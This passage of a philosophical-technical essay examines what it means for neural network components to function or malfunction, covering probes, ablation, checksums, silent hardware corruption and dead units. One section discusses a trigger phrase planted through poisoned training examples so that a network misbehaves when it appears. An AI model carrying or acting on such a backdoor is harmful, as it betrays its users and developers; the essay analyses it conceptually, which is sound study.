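Some of a component's effects never influenced its training. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Othello-GPT, a small network that other researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Those researchers then trained probes, small programs that try to extract a particular piece of information from a network's activations. The probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

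As Goldstein and Levinstein point out, a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. The activations might contain a record of the moves, from which the probe itself computed the position. The network would then carry information about the board that had never helped reduce its error. If a fault erased that information, the probe would stop working, but nothing in the network would have malfunctioned.

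The researchers checked this by editing the activations to change the colour of a square, and the network's predictions changed to match the new position. This shows that the trained network uses the information. The historical account also requires that this use reduced error during training, which is a safe inference here because the network was trained only to predict moves.

Training can also keep a component that has a side effect that increases the error. It presumably kept the Arabic-script feature despite its effect on full stops.

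A component may also be a leftover from the random weights with which training began. Suppose a ReLU unit starts with such a low bias that no training text ever activates it. Its weights never get a gradient, so they keep their random values, apart from any weight decay. If an unusual input later activates the unit, the activity is neither right nor wrong, because training gave the unit no function. For the same reason, the unit isn't broken or in rare use. An activity count might not distinguish it from a rarely used unit, but comparing its weights with a saved copy of the starting weights would, since training would have changed a rarely used unit's weights much more.

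A weight can also start at the right value. If w had been 0.5 from the beginning, the score would already have been 1, and training would not have changed w. Training would have corrected any other value, just as Frankfurt's manipulator would have stepped in if necessary, but no correction was needed. A strictly historical account seems to give this weight no function. In practice, such pure cases are rare, because different batches of text push a weight in slightly different directions, and the corrections that keep it near 0.5 are part of its actual history.

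Inputs that never appeared in training raise a question about how broadly to describe a function. Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves. Goldstein and Levinstein report that researchers left out all games with one of these openings, and the network did equally well on them anyway. Suppose a fault then made one component fail only in those games. If its function is to track the colour of a square, it malfunctions. If its function is to track the colour of that square in games with the other three openings, it doesn't. The two descriptions agree on every game in the training data, so the training error can't show which is correct. (The same goes for toads. Their visual system responds to small, dark, moving objects, which in the past were often flies, and Neander takes it to represent such objects.)

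The broader description is usually more sensible, because the network uses the same weights in all four kinds of game. But the untrained embedding of a glitch token has no trained function to describe.

### Later training

A component's role can change during training. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network that learned modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock. At first it memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. After 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned a general method, and it then lost the parts that did the memorising. Those parts had reduced the error early on, but by the end they were no longer needed. Their function had lapsed, so it would be odd to call their loss damage.

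Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, can also give a component a new function. Internet text often repeats popular misconceptions, so a unit that makes a model more likely to repeat one may improve its predictions. If people then rank the model's answers by whether they are true, fine-tuning on those rankings may change the unit so that it makes a correction more likely instead. A fault that restored the old response would now cause a malfunction, even though producing that response was once the unit's function.

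A component's function is better judged by which effect explains its current weights, however long ago training produced them. Many biologists count only recent selection, but counting only recent training would be a mistake for rarely used components. Fine-tuning on text that lacks a rare script leaves the weights of the unit for that script alone. Under a rule that counted only the last stage of training, the unit would lose its function even though it hadn't changed.

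Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model can even acquire a function from a prompt. If a user lists several colour names with their numerical codes, the examples may set a standard for the next answer. Such a function would last only as long as the prompt and wouldn't appear in any record of the weights.

### What makes a damaged component the same one

The scrambled unit can only malfunction if it is still the unit that training shaped to respond to the script. For units and weights, position settles this, just as it does across copies of a file, and later layers still receive the unit's activation from the same place. (An engineer could swap two units, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, without changing the network's output. Position therefore identifies a unit only if nobody has rearranged the file.)

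Features don't have positions of this kind, since they are directions that spread across many units. Suppose a layer has only two units, whose activations on the rare script are 3 and 4. These can be written as

(3, 4) = 5 × (0.6, 0.8)

The feature's direction is (0.6, 0.8), and its strength is 5. A fault now holds the second unit at zero, so the script produces activations of 3 and 0. Measured along the old direction, the strength is

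(3 × 0.6) + (0 × 0.8) = 1.8

An engineer with a record of the old direction would correctly calculate that the feature's strength had fallen from 5 to 1.8. Another engineer, who analysed only the damaged network, might correctly calculate that it had a feature with direction (1, 0) and strength 3, and then conclude that this was a healthy feature for the script.

Training gives a reason to prefer the first report. It also shaped the later layers. Suppose their weights still combine the two units in the proportions 0.6 and 0.8. These layers now get 1.8 where they used to get 5, and the network becomes worse at predicting the script. The rest of the network still depends on the old direction. If training continued after the fault, the later layers might adjust to the direction (1, 0), and there would then be a good case for calling it a new feature with its own function.

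### The planted trigger

When the planted trigger phrase appeared in training, a stronger response from the unit reduced the error, because the examples paired the phrase with the bad behaviour. Causing that behaviour is therefore the unit's trained function. The unit is in rare use as long as nobody types the phrase, and it is working properly if somebody types it and the network misbehaves. If a flipped bit stopped the unit from responding, that would be a malfunction, even though the network's users would be better off.

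If a component's function depends on its history, the trigger can work properly without being worth keeping, like Garson's antibodies that attack healthy tissue.

Whether a unit's trained function conflicts with the developer's purpose depends on who planted the trigger. If an outsider slipped the examples into the training data, the unit's trained function is to make the network misbehave, though the developer wanted it to behave well. If the developer planted the trigger, the trained function matches the developer's purpose, and users rather than the developer would call the result a fault.

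Like the rare unit, the trigger may survive later training on text that never activates it. If a unit has hardly ever been active but training clearly shaped its weights, that is good evidence that it has a trained function. To learn whether that function is worth having, an engineer must find out what behaviour the training examples encouraged.

### Roles that nobody knew about

The developer's purpose could be the better standard for a manufactured thing, but developers rarely have purposes for individual components. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) describes an image model that developed a group of units for detecting curves, which no one had built in as a separate module.

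Hurshman concluded in 2024 that components of opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work. On this view, a component that stops performing a role nobody knew about hasn't failed to do anything its developers intended. A selected-effect theorist would say that the developers' ignorance doesn't matter, since hearts had the function of pumping blood long before anyone discovered it.

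*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) defends a third position, that people's intentions can give a component a function nobody knows about. A system's "deployment function" is what people design, deploy or use it to do. A component has the function of doing F if doing F contributes to the system's deployment function. For example, the Romans wanted concrete that would last in seawater, and theirs did because certain minerals in it formed plates that resisted fractures. Forming those plates was the minerals' function, even though the Romans didn't know about them.

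The reason to prefer deployment functions to trained ones is that researchers usually study a network's components to predict its failures and make it more useful. They therefore care about the tasks people now use it for, which may differ from the task it was trained on. Suppose a company uses a network only to answer customers in English, and the unit that responds to the rare script is scrambled. The unit has lost its trained function, but it wasn't contributing to the company's use of the network. If the company later opened the service to readers of the script, the unit's inactivity would begin to matter. Deployment functions seem to be the right guide to what needs repairing, although they allow a unit to acquire a function without any change in its weights.

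Malfunction is harder to account for. The scrambled unit no longer contributes to anything, so the definition, taken literally, implies that it no longer has the function it is failing to perform. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* says that a component malfunctions when it fails to make its "characteristic" contribution. But someone has to determine what is characteristic, either from what the unit did before, which reintroduces history, or from what other copies do, which reintroduces the comparison group.

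If the shared fault arose before the company released the network, the component has never made the missing contribution in any deployed copy. Its training history is a clearer basis for judging whether it is malfunctioning. Training shaped the weight to have a certain effect, and if a later change removed that effect, the component is malfunctioning in every copy. The answer would be different if the weight had been corrupted halfway through training, because later steps could have adjusted it and the weights around it until the network relied on what began as an error.

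Deployment functions don't settle the case of the planted trigger either. The unit contributes nothing to answering customers' questions, so it has no function relative to the company's purpose. But it does contribute to what the person who planted it designed the network to do. If anyone who designs or uses a system can give it a function, the account has to allow conflicting functions, as Garson's does.

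### Training error in place of survival

On organisational accounts, a part's function is what it does to help keep the organism alive, so these accounts would avoid the question of whose purpose counts. But although later layers of a network depend on earlier ones, no layer builds or repairs another. A network's weights normally stay the same during use, however badly it answers, and people and machines outside the network keep the weight file intact.

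A network in training looks a little more like an organism, since its outputs affect the error, the error changes the weights, and the weights determine the next outputs. We might treat low error as the network's equivalent of staying alive. The gradient would then correspond to Barandiaran's normative field, since it shows which way each weight should move to reduce the error.

The comparison fails in two ways. A cell without enough food dies, but a network whose loss rises from 2 to 3 only predicts less well, and someone has to decide how much loss is too much. Developers also choose the network's training text and the formula for its error, whereas a cell's needs come from its own chemistry. If the ideal score in the earlier example had been 0 instead of 1, the same procedure would have lowered the weight instead of raising it.

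One could instead treat the network as part of a larger system that does maintain itself, such as the company that runs it. The company uses customers' payments for answers to pay for the servers, so the network helps keep the company going, much as an organ helps keep an animal alive. The planted trigger would then be harmful because it could drive customers away. But the rare unit would have a function only if the readers of its script, or something else the unit made possible, brought in enough money to matter.

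## Faults measured against a specification or an intact copy

An engineer can avoid many of these disputes by comparing a part with its specification or with a copy known to be undamaged. Neither comparison requires a record of how often the part is active.

### Standards that come from the maker

Schwartz's laser printer is a cheap model for home offices. Compared with other printers on the market, it does poorly on speed, resolution, durability and the range of papers it accepts. He still says it is "in perfect working order", because it does exactly what its makers planned. An expensive office printer that slowed to the same speed would need repair.

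Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015), in *On malfunctioning software*, base a definition on this kind of standard. They say an individual artefact dysfunctions if it performs its function less reliably or less effectively than one can justifiably expect of its type. An old windscreen wiper that leaves streaks is ineffective. A car's starter motor with a few missing teeth is unreliable, because it fails whenever the gap lines up with the flywheel. The defect is always there, although the driver may not notice it for weeks. The definition concerns capacity, so an anti-aircraft missile can miss its target without being defective.

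Much depends on the word "justifiably". A cheap dart gun should be about as accurate as others of its model, not as accurate as a professional one. Floridi and colleagues warn against comparing a broken dart gun with other broken dart guns, but they postpone a full account of which expectations are justified. If the expectation comes from the maker's specification, the warning is easy to follow. If it comes from how most dart guns perform, Kingma's question about which comparison group to use applies again.

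An artefact can also do its job and still be faulty. Floridi and colleagues call this misfunction, and their examples include a film camera that takes good pictures but overheats and may burn the user. They don't call the camera dysfunctional, because they treat safety as a constraint on how it performs its function rather than as part of the function. Their reason is that nobody could list all the harms a camera is supposed not to cause.

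In 2015, Floridi and colleagues counted a bad side effect as a misfunction only if comparable products could avoid it without extraordinary effort. Pollution from cars didn't qualify, because no comparable car could meet that condition, but they expected this to change as cleaner vehicles became available. They say the test isn't statistical. An oven that scorches the kitchen floor is at fault because ovens don't have to do that, regardless of how many do.

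This fits the planted trigger well. The developers could have trained a comparable network without the trigger, so the network misfunctions from its users' point of view, even if every copy has it. But Floridi and colleagues also describe misfunction as producing unintended effects, and whoever planted the trigger intended its effect.

### Whether software can malfunction

Floridi and colleagues argue that a copy of a program can't dysfunction. Suppose a programmer means to multiply two numbers but writes an instruction to add them. Given 3 and 4, the program returns 7 instead of 12. Every copy does the same, so none is less reliable than the rest. The programmer made the error, and each copy correctly carries out the program as written.

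They treat other apparent cases similarly. If a compiler makes a mistake translating a program into machine instructions, the fault lies with the compiler. If a scratch on a CD-ROM corrupts one instruction, they think it debatable whether the software malfunctions, but lean towards blaming the hardware.

They don't think individual copies can misfunction either. In 2008, an update to the online game EVE Online included a file with the same name as one the operating system needed to start, and several thousand computers failed to start. There were no normal copies of the update to compare with the harmful ones. They allow only that a program as a type can misfunction when compared with another that does the same job. A word processor that restarts whenever someone indents Arabic text misfunctions if a rival program doesn't do this. If there is no rival, they compare it with a possible program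 that meets the same requirements. They concede that even these cases are errors of design.

A network's weights don't fit this scheme neatly, because nobody wrote them on purpose the way somebody writes a program's source code. If the master file defines the type, the shared fault isn't a departure from the type, because each copy has exactly the weight that the type has. The fault would then be a design error, even though nobody designed the weights. If the type is instead the set of weights that training produced, the master file is itself a damaged copy. The second description is more useful, because it means there was a correct value to restore.

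### Computing the wrong thing

A program that adds instead of multiplying works, but doesn't do what its programmer intended. Chris Tucker calls this miscomputation and distinguishes it from breakdown in *How to Explain Miscomputation* (2018). A calculator with a dead battery computes nothing, so it can't miscompute.

In Tucker's account, a device's computation depends only on its internal organisation, meaning which inputs it distinguishes and how its outputs depend on them. But the computation it should perform depends at least partly on something outside it, such as a designer's intentions, an evolutionary history or the needs of a larger system. A brain lesion can therefore change what the brain computes without changing what it should compute.

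Piccinini holds that a system computes only if computing is one of its teleological functions. Tucker agrees that purposes can supply the standard. His complaint is that they can't identify what a broken device is actually computing. Piccinini suggested to him that we sort the states of a broken device in the way that properly working devices of its kind sort them. Tucker tests this on two devices that take voltages as inputs:

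| | Working device | Damaged device |
|---|---|---|
| Voltages it treats as 0 | Up to 3 | Up to 6 |
| Voltages it treats as 1 | Above 5 | Above 8 |
| Inputs | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |
| Output | 3 | 3 |
| Computation, sorted the working device's way | 1 and 1 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 0 |
| Computation, sorted the device's own way | 1 and 1 give 0 | 0 and 0 give 0 |

Sorted in the working device's way, both devices have performed the required computation. But the damaged device can't distinguish 6 volts from 3, which is exactly what is wrong with it, and Piccinini's suggestion hides this. The suggestion also implies that a device whose output is stuck at 2 volts is computing, although its inputs make no difference to its output. (An amended version, which requires the right kind of internal structure, excludes the stuck device but still gets the damaged one wrong.)

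A drawback of Tucker's view is that solar systems may turn out to compute. He considers this minor, but offers a compromise to anyone who disagrees, in which purposes determine whether a thing computes at all and its internal structure determines what it computes. Either way, Tucker needs a standard from outside the device to call a computation wrong, and he says any of the usual theories can provide it.

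The scrambled unit miscomputes in Tucker's sense. It is active on what look like random tokens, but its corrupted weights still determine an activation for every set of inputs. A unit that an overheated chip holds at zero doesn't compute. Both units may be rarely active, so an engineer has to check how each unit's output depends on its inputs to tell them apart.

To tell that the scrambled unit's computation is wrong, the engineer also needs to know what its weights should be. The standard for the chip is much simpler, because the chip should multiply a unit's inputs by the stored weights and add up the results correctly whatever the unit is for.

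### Checking the arithmetic

Suppose a layer has two units and two inputs. The first unit's weights are 1 and 2, and the second's are 3 and 4. Engineers write these weights as a grid, or matrix, with one row for each unit. With inputs of 5 and 6, and no biases, the outputs before any curve is applied are:

first unit: (1 × 5) + (2 × 6) = 17

second unit: (3 × 5) + (4 × 6) = 39

total: 17 + 39 = 56

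There is another way to get the total. Add up each column of weights, which gives 1 + 3 = 4 and 2 + 4 = 6, and apply these sums to the inputs:

(4 × 5) + (6 × 6) = 56

The totals have to agree because both methods add up the same four products. An engineer can therefore calculate the column sums once, while the weights are intact, and store them as a checksum.

Now suppose a bit flips and turns the weight 4 into 12 (in binary, 0100 becomes 1100). The second unit's output rises to 87, and the outputs sum to 104. The stored column sums still give 56, so the check fails. It would fail on these inputs even if they occurred only once in a billion tokens.

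The discrepancy of 48 is the error in the weight, 8, multiplied by the input, 6. If that input had been zero, there would have been no discrepancy. The rare unit's activation is zero on nearly every token, so if the weight that carries it to the next layer became corrupted, a check on that layer's outputs would pass until the script appeared. It would then fail on the first token where the damage changed the outputs. An engineer could find the fault sooner by adding up the columns of stored weights again, which requires no input. In the two-unit example, the sums would be 4 and 14 instead of 4 and 6.

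Memory chips protect data with error-correcting codes, which store extra bits alongside it. Altenbernd and colleagues explain that the most common kind can correct one flipped bit and detect two, but may miss three or more. These codes also can't detect calculation errors, such as when a processor reads a weight correctly but multiplies it wrongly. A checksum on the outputs can catch such errors.

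### What a checksum leaves open

Computers round their results, so two correct methods can give slightly different totals. The 16-bit format that Altenbernd and colleagues used stores numbers between 32 and 64 only to the nearest 0.25. Real layers also add up thousands of products, so engineers have to tolerate small discrepancies and can miss small corruptions as a result. If the lowest bit of the weight 4 flipped in this format, the weight would become 4.03125 and the second unit's exact output would rise from 39 to 39.1875. Rounding could easily cause a difference of that size. Such errors are usually harmless, judging by the finding that only flips in the bits for a number's order of magnitude had measurable effects.

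Checksums of this kind also work only for multiplication and addition, because the totals before and after a nonlinear activation function have no simple relation. For example, if two units have sums of 3 and −1, their total is 2, but ReLU turns them into 3 and 0, which total 3.

A more serious problem is that a checksum records whatever weights were there when someone calculated it. If the engineer had calculated the column sums after the flip, they would have been 4 and 14. Applied to the inputs, they give (4 × 5) + (14 × 6) = 104, which equals the sum of the faulty outputs. For a similar reason, checksums can't detect bad learning. The image model that identified fish by the fishermen's fingers would pass every check if its chips correctly used the weights that training gave it.

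When many copies share a fault, it can be unclear which copy is authoritative. Suppose the master file and a thousand running copies all have the value 12 for a weight, and one old backup has the value 4. A checksum shows that the backup differs from the other files, but not which value is correct. A majority vote would choose 12, as would an engineer who assumed that the file that differed was damaged, which is often a reasonable guess.

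To determine which value is correct, the engineer has to find out when each file was written and what happened in between. If the developers deliberately trained the network further after making the backup, 12 may be correct and the backup's 4 out of date. If the weight was 4 when training ended and became 12 during a transfer between disks, the backup is right and all the other files are wrong. Which file is authoritative depends on the files' history, not on the number of copies. If training gives weights their functions, the natural choice is the last version training produced.

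A fault during training is harder to deal with. A network is usually trained on many machines, each of which calculates gradients from its own share of the text. All the machines then apply the combined result to their own copies of the weights. Engineers can compare checksums across the machines to find a copy that has diverged. But Altenbernd and colleagues point out that this misses errors in calculating the gradients. Such an error enters the combined result, so every machine applies the same wrong update and the checksums still match. There may then be no intact version of the new weights.

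### Experiments with faulty processors

Before engineers studied the effects on language models, they knew that some processors silently return wrong results. Two reports from 2021, Meta's *Silent data corruptions at scale* and Google's *Cores that don't count*, described the problem in large computing fleets. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites both for the finding that a device's defect can cause errors only at certain temperatures or levels of use. A defective chip may therefore give correct results nearly all the time, so a low error rate doesn't show that a chip is free of defects.

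Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had removed from service after they failed its tests. In one test, the provider compared the results of a small training run with correct values calculated in advance. The researchers paired each faulty machine with a healthy one and trained identical models on both. Healthy machines all gave exactly the same results, so any difference within a pair came from the faulty hardware.

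Error rates varied widely between machines. The researchers compared the outputs of each attention block and each block of units on faulty and healthy machines, then replaced the faulty results with the healthy ones so that errors couldn't build up. On the worst machine, nearly 3% of the numbers that attention blocks produced were wrong. On another, the only errors were in the backward calculation for blocks of units, at a rate of about one number in 135 trillion. Three machines made no errors in this test, although each had failed the provider's tests. Errors came in bursts, separated by long periods without any.

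Frequent comparison lowered the error rate because it slowed the chips down, and chips under less load made fewer errors. One machine rarely made errors when the researchers compared results after every block, but its gradients were wrong at every step when they compared only once per step.

In a longer experiment, the researchers let the errors accumulate. The weights on the faulty machines drifted away from those on the healthy ones, while the loss stayed almost identical. One machine's weights showed no difference for 450 steps and then diverged quickly. The researchers think the faults only pushed training onto a different path, because the weights drifted apart at similar rates on most machines even though the machines' fault rates differed greatly.

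They also fine-tuned Mistral 7B to answer multiple-choice questions. Most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. These models differed from the healthy machine's model on some answers, but no more often than a model trained on a healthy machine with its data in a different order. On one set of questions, however, the loss on a faulty machine jumped near the end of fine-tuning, and the resulting model got every question wrong, while the healthy machine's model got about 91% right. Other runs had similar jumps earlier and recovered, so the damage depended partly on when the fault occurred.

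The study is unusually valuable because these are real faults, but its 15 machines were removed for failing tests, so they can't show how common such faults are. The best figures on frequency still come from Google's and Meta's training runs, and those count only the incidents that somebody noticed.

Ma and colleagues found that column-sum checksums did not reliably detect the faults on these machines. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest that the faults lay outside the matrix-multiplication circuits. Ma and colleagues concluded that repeating the calculation may be the best way to detect silent corruption. At each step, a spare machine could repeat the work of a different machine and compare gradients. They mention that Google used a similar method when training Gemini.

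Altenbernd and colleagues tested a version that needs less computation, because it repeats the latest training step only when the size of the weight updates changes suddenly. Odd text or a difficult stage of training can also cause such a change. If the text is the cause, repeating the calculation should give the same update. An intermittent hardware fault probably won't repeat itself exactly, so a different update suggests a fault.

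They tested the method by injecting faults about once every 100 steps, each lasting up to five steps, over runs of 10,000 steps. The final losses were:

| Size of model | No faults | Faults | Faults, with suspicious steps repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million weights | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million weights | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion weights | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

The detector added about 1% to the running time, and each uncorrected fault set progress back by roughly 30 to 40 steps. The results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers switched the faults off while a step was being repeated, and a chip that made the same mistake twice would have passed. All the runs used a single processor, so they don't show how well the method works across thousands.

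The harm a fault does also depends on how often it recurs. In shorter runs of 1,000 steps on the smallest model, the loss without faults was 4.30. A fault at every step raised it to 7.38, a fault in one step out of ten raised it to 4.77, and a fault in one step out of a thousand left it at 4.30.

The effect of a fault also depends on where it occurs. Altenbernd and colleagues found that faults in the forward pass, when the network makes its predictions, mostly had brief effects, while faults in the backward pass, when it calculates gradients, did lasting damage. *TrainSDC*, however, reports that some forward faults also have persistent effects, namely those in the calculations that set the attention weights. It therefore repeats only those calculations and protects the rest by other means. Together, these measures added between 1.65% and 6.76% to the running time on two small models.

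### Three bugs outside the weights

A service can also give bad answers even when every component of its network matches the specification or the intact copy. Anthropic's postmortem of problems in August and September 2025 describes three overlapping bugs, one of which put Thai and Chinese characters into English answers.

The earliest fault began on 5 August, when the company's system started sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take in much longer texts. This affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed requests among its servers increased the errors, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. The rate on Google's cloud service stayed below 0.0004%. Because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the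 same server, some people had repeated trouble while others saw nothing wrong.

The bug that produced the foreign characters lasted from 25 August to 2 September. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context, and it caused obvious errors in code.

An earlier workaround had hidden the third bug, which was in the approximate method that Claude's servers used to find the most probable next tokens quickly. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the servers sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they added the workaround. They later traced the problem to a mismatch in precision. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so different steps could give different tokens the highest probability. In late August 2025, the engineers fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed the separate bug in the approximate method.

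That method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the outcome. The engineers could still recognise the results as wrong because the method had a clear specification, to find the most probable tokens, and the same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. They replaced the method with an exact one that was slightly slower.

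Anthropic's routine evaluations missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and partly because the scores were noisy. For example, if a model normally gets 80% of 1,000 test questions right, chance alone would typically move its score by about 1.3 percentage points. Sending 0.8% of the questions to the wrong servers would affect eight of them, and even if the model got all eight wrong instead of right, its score would fall by only 0.8 points.

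The complaints were also hard to interpret because each bug had different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, so they often couldn't examine the failures users described. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the company didn't immediately connect them to that day's routine change.

Anthropic traced none of the three bugs to the weights, so a checksum of the weight file would presumably have passed throughout. The service failed to meet the company's own requirement that users should get answers of the same quality whichever hardware produced them. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and it planned to run them continuously on its live systems. It also added tests for unexpected characters, which have to take the prompt into account because a user who asks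 for a Thai translation should get Thai characters.

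## Testing whether a rarely active component works

A checksum or an intact copy can reveal that a component has changed, but not what the component does for the network. To find that out, an engineer has to experiment on it:

1. Find inputs that should engage the component.
2. Record its response to them.
3. Ablate the component and run the network on the same inputs again.
4. Measure how much the loss rises on those inputs, and how much it rises on average over ordinary text.

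Finding inputs that activate the component is often the hardest part of the test. If a unit responds to a rare script, its activations point to that script, but a component that has never been active gives no such evidence. Researchers can then try different kinds of input in turn, as *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) does with languages. It counts a unit as activated by a passage if removing the unit changes the network's resulting representation by more than a set amount, whatever the unit's value. It then links the unit to a language if text in that language consistently activates it. A unit that responds only to an untested language would still look inactive.

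### Why averages hide rare functions

A language model's loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to that token, and the unit of this loss is the nat. A probability of 0.2 gives a loss of about 1.6 nats. Suppose that ablating the rare unit raises the loss by 2 nats on tokens of its script. Each extra nat divides the probability by about 2.7, so 2 nats divide it by about 7.4, and a probability of 0.2 falls to 0.027. But the script makes up only 1 in 10,000 tokens, so the average loss rises by just

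0.0001 × 2 = 0.0002 nats

A unit that helps very slightly with every token could have the same average effect:

| Rise in loss after ablation, in nats | Rare unit | Slightly useful unit |
|---|---|---|
| On each rare-script token | 2 | 0.0002 |
| On each other token | 0 | 0.0002 |
| Average | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Total over a million tokens | 200 | 200 |

An engineer who removed every unit with an average effect below 0.001 nats would remove both. Nobody would notice the loss of the slightly useful unit, but readers of the script would find the model much worse. (Averaging did the same to Thorell's measure of efficiency.)

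Testing on more text doesn't help, because the average effect really is that small. Comparing the two runs token by token works better. In a million tokens, about 100 would show a jump of roughly 2 nats and the rest would show no change. The engineer could then look at what those 100 tokens have in common, which would identify the script even if nobody had suspected it.

By contrast, ablating the scrambled unit changes almost nothing on the script, because the unit was already at zero on nearly every token. The test therefore distinguishes two units with identical activity counts.

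### What to put in the component's place

An engineer who ablates a component has to replace its output with some value, because later layers use that output in their computations. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average output over some reference text, and resample ablation uses its output on another input, chosen at random.

Each method can put the network into a state that never arises in normal use. If a component's output always lies between 8 and 12, setting it to zero gives later layers an input they never normally receive. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) points out that zeroing even an irrelevant component could therefore disrupt relevant ones in later layers. If a unit outputs only 0 and 10, equally often, mean ablation would set it to 5, a value it never takes. Resampling uses a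 value the component does produce, but that value may conflict with the rest of the network's activations on the current input.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a component can do harm. The replacement can delete information the network needed, or it can "spoof" the later layers by inserting false or inconsistent information. Only the harm from deletion shows how much the component mattered. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the component with the constant that gives the lowest loss. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, finds this constant by gradient descent, starting from the component's mean.

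Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation had 11.1% of the effect of zero ablation, 17.7% of the effect of resampling and 33.0% of the effect of mean ablation. So most of the effect that the older methods measured was spoofing. Li and Janson tested one task on one small model, and they ablated attention heads and whole blocks, not single units.

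For the rare unit, the choice of reference text matters more than the choice of method. Suppose its activation is 2 on 95% of its script's tokens and zero otherwise. The replacement values would be:

| Method | Reference text is ordinary text | Reference text is all in the script |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | About 0.0002 | 1.9 |
| Resample | Almost always 0 | 2 in 95% of cases |

If all the reference text is in the script, mean ablation leaves the unit almost fully on. The loss would hardly change, so an engineer might conclude that the unit does nothing. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete only information that varies across the reference text and preserve whatever is constant. Optimal ablation has the same weakness, since the best constant for text in the script would probably be close to 2.

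The usual objection to zero ablation is weaker here because the rare unit is at zero on nearly every token, so later layers usually receive that value. They seldom receive it on the script, however.

### Units that never respond

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ran more than 20 million tokens through OPT, a family of ReLU models. In some layers of the largest model, which has 66 billion weights, over 70% of units were never active. These "dead" units were in the first half of the network.

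Voita and colleagues note that a dead unit may be unable to respond to anything, or may respond to a pattern so rare that it never came up. A sample of 20 million tokens can't rule out the second possibility. If each token were an independent draw, a unit that is active on 1 in 7 million tokens would have about a 6% chance of never activating in that sample, but it would activate more than 14,000 times in a training set of 100 billion tokens.

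The weights sometimes settle the matter. Many transformers rescale the input to each block to a fixed length, where the length of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares. A unit's weighted sum is largest when the input points in the same direction as its weights, so

largest possible sum = (length of weights × length of input) + bias

If a ReLU unit's weight vector has length 0.5, its input has length 10 and its bias is −6, the weighted sum plus the bias can't exceed 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1, so the unit can never respond. With a bias of −4, the total could reach 1, but perhaps only for an input that no text produces, so the calculation can't prove that any text will activate the unit.

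Voita and colleagues also found many units like the rare unit. The largest OPT model has 5,351 token detectors, each of which detects a few tokens, such as the different forms of "weather". A detector activates at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens appears, and those tokens account for at least 95% of its activations. Other units were active only at the first few positions of a text, regardless of the words. An engineer who recorded activity only after those positions would count these units as dead.

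Inactivity on one example is even weaker evidence. *Sharing Matters* (2024) reports that fewer than 10% of inactive units stayed inactive across all examples of a task, and advises caution about removing them.

The OPT counts predate 2025, and their definition of "dead" doesn't carry over directly to most current models. *Prox* (2026) notes that ReLU has largely given way to designs such as SwiGLU, which Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral use. A SwiGLU unit computes two weighted sums, u and g, and combines them:

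activation = u × g ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

If u is 3 and g is −1, the activation is about −0.8. Researchers often treated the unit as switched off whenever g was negative. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes a unit sensitive to the word "again" whose effect, in some contexts, depends on the curve's negative values.

Voita and colleagues suggested that many units in large models may be rarely or never active because these models have enough units to reserve some for individual words. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) found a different cause of dead units in models trained with Muon, a popular procedure for turning gradients into weight changes. Under Muon, a unit with small gradients can get small updates, which keep its contribution small and so keep its gradients small. When they changed the procedure to even out the updates,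 the dead units disappeared from their networks. Muon is newer than OPT, so it can't explain OPT's dead units, but the result shows that a unit can be dead because its updates during training were too small.

Dewulf and colleagues then looked for dead units in two published models. They counted a unit as dead if it had both very small activations and very little influence on the updates Muon would make. About 5,630 of the 524,288 units in Rnj-1 met this definition, nearly all in the early layers. In Laguna-XS.2, about 28% of the units in the first layer met it.

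Over 99% of the units that were dead on one collection of text were dead on all four collections tested, which covered web text, code and mathematics. The researchers infer that these units contribute little on any data, rather than specialising in one kind. This is good evidence against a specialism in code or mathematics, but a unit that responds only to a writing system missing from all four collections would also have appeared dead. The researchers also concede that, once training is over, it is hard to distinguish a dead unit from one that represents a stable feature. A record of the unit's updates during training would help to distinguish the two.

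A feature can be dead because of how it was extracted rather than because of the network under study. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) extracted 9,216 features from a Gemini model that turns text into lists of numbers for search. When only 64 features could be active at once, 29% of them never responded to any of the training data. Allowing 256 reduced this to 4%. Keeping the limit at 64 but changing the extraction method to make idle features account for what the others had missed reduced it to 0.4%. The Gemini model was the same throughout, so most of these features were dead because of the extraction method.

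### Extreme values that a network needs

Other components stand out because their values are very large. In many language models, a few activations are several orders of magnitude larger than the rest, mostly on the first token and on punctuation. An engineer might mistake one for the result of a flipped bit.

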